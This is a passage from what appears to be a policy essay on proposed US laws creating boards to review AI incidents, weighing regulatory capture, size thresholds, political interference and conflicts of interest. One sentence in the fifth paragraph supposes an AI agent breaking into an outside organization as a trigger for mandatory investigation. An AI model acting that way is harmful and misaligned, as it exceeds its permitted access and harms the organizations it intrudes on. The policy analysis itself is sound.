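David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The worry is that large companies support expensive rules because smaller rivals cannot afford them. Simple arithmetic gives this some support. If answering recommendations and paying for checks cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be 1.5% of its AI spending at the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold of $1 billion over three years, and 0.15% at the upper threshold.

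But 1.5% is unlikely to determine whether a company survives, and the bill would not cover developers that spend less than $1 billion. The objection is also much stronger against licenses and permission to train, which every covered company needs before it can compete, than against duties that follow an incident. A developer with no serious incidents would receive few recommendations. A large developer could still try to shape a recommendation to suit its own systems and burden other developers. The board should therefore ask for results, such as a complete record of each test, and let companies choose how to achieve them.

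A size threshold can exclude companies with dangerous systems. The Kill Switch Act would generally apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the AI systems it covers, so it could miss a new company with a very capable model and few customers. Because the duty to answer is very easy to meet, a legislature could apply it to any developer whose system was involved in a serious incident, regardless of size.

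Companies and politicians would also have more reason to try to control a board with more legal power, including who sat on it, what it investigated and when it published. Even the NTSB is not immune to political pressure, since President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025. Herr (2024), a cybersecurity researcher, told the Senate that there had been significant battles over the NTSB's membership and independence, and that similar debates about a cyber board would be useful.

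Markey's bill would allow no more than three of the five members to come from one party. That would help, but a president could still leave seats empty, as has happened at the Chemical Safety Board. A statute could make the system depend less on the members. It could require an investigation whenever an agent broke into an outside organization, so that nobody had to decide whether to investigate a particular company. The deadlines for answers, plans and checks could run automatically, and staff could publish missed deadlines without a vote.

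Conflicts of interest are a more justified complaint. Hanson reports that Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the Cyber Safety Review Board had no accountability mechanism to prevent them. Warner's bill would put experts from AI companies on its Risk Board and rely on disclosure and recusal to manage their conflicts. That may be acceptable for a body that writes best practices, but a board that decides whether a developer's repair is adequate should have full-time members with no stake in any developer, and should hear from company experts as witnesses.
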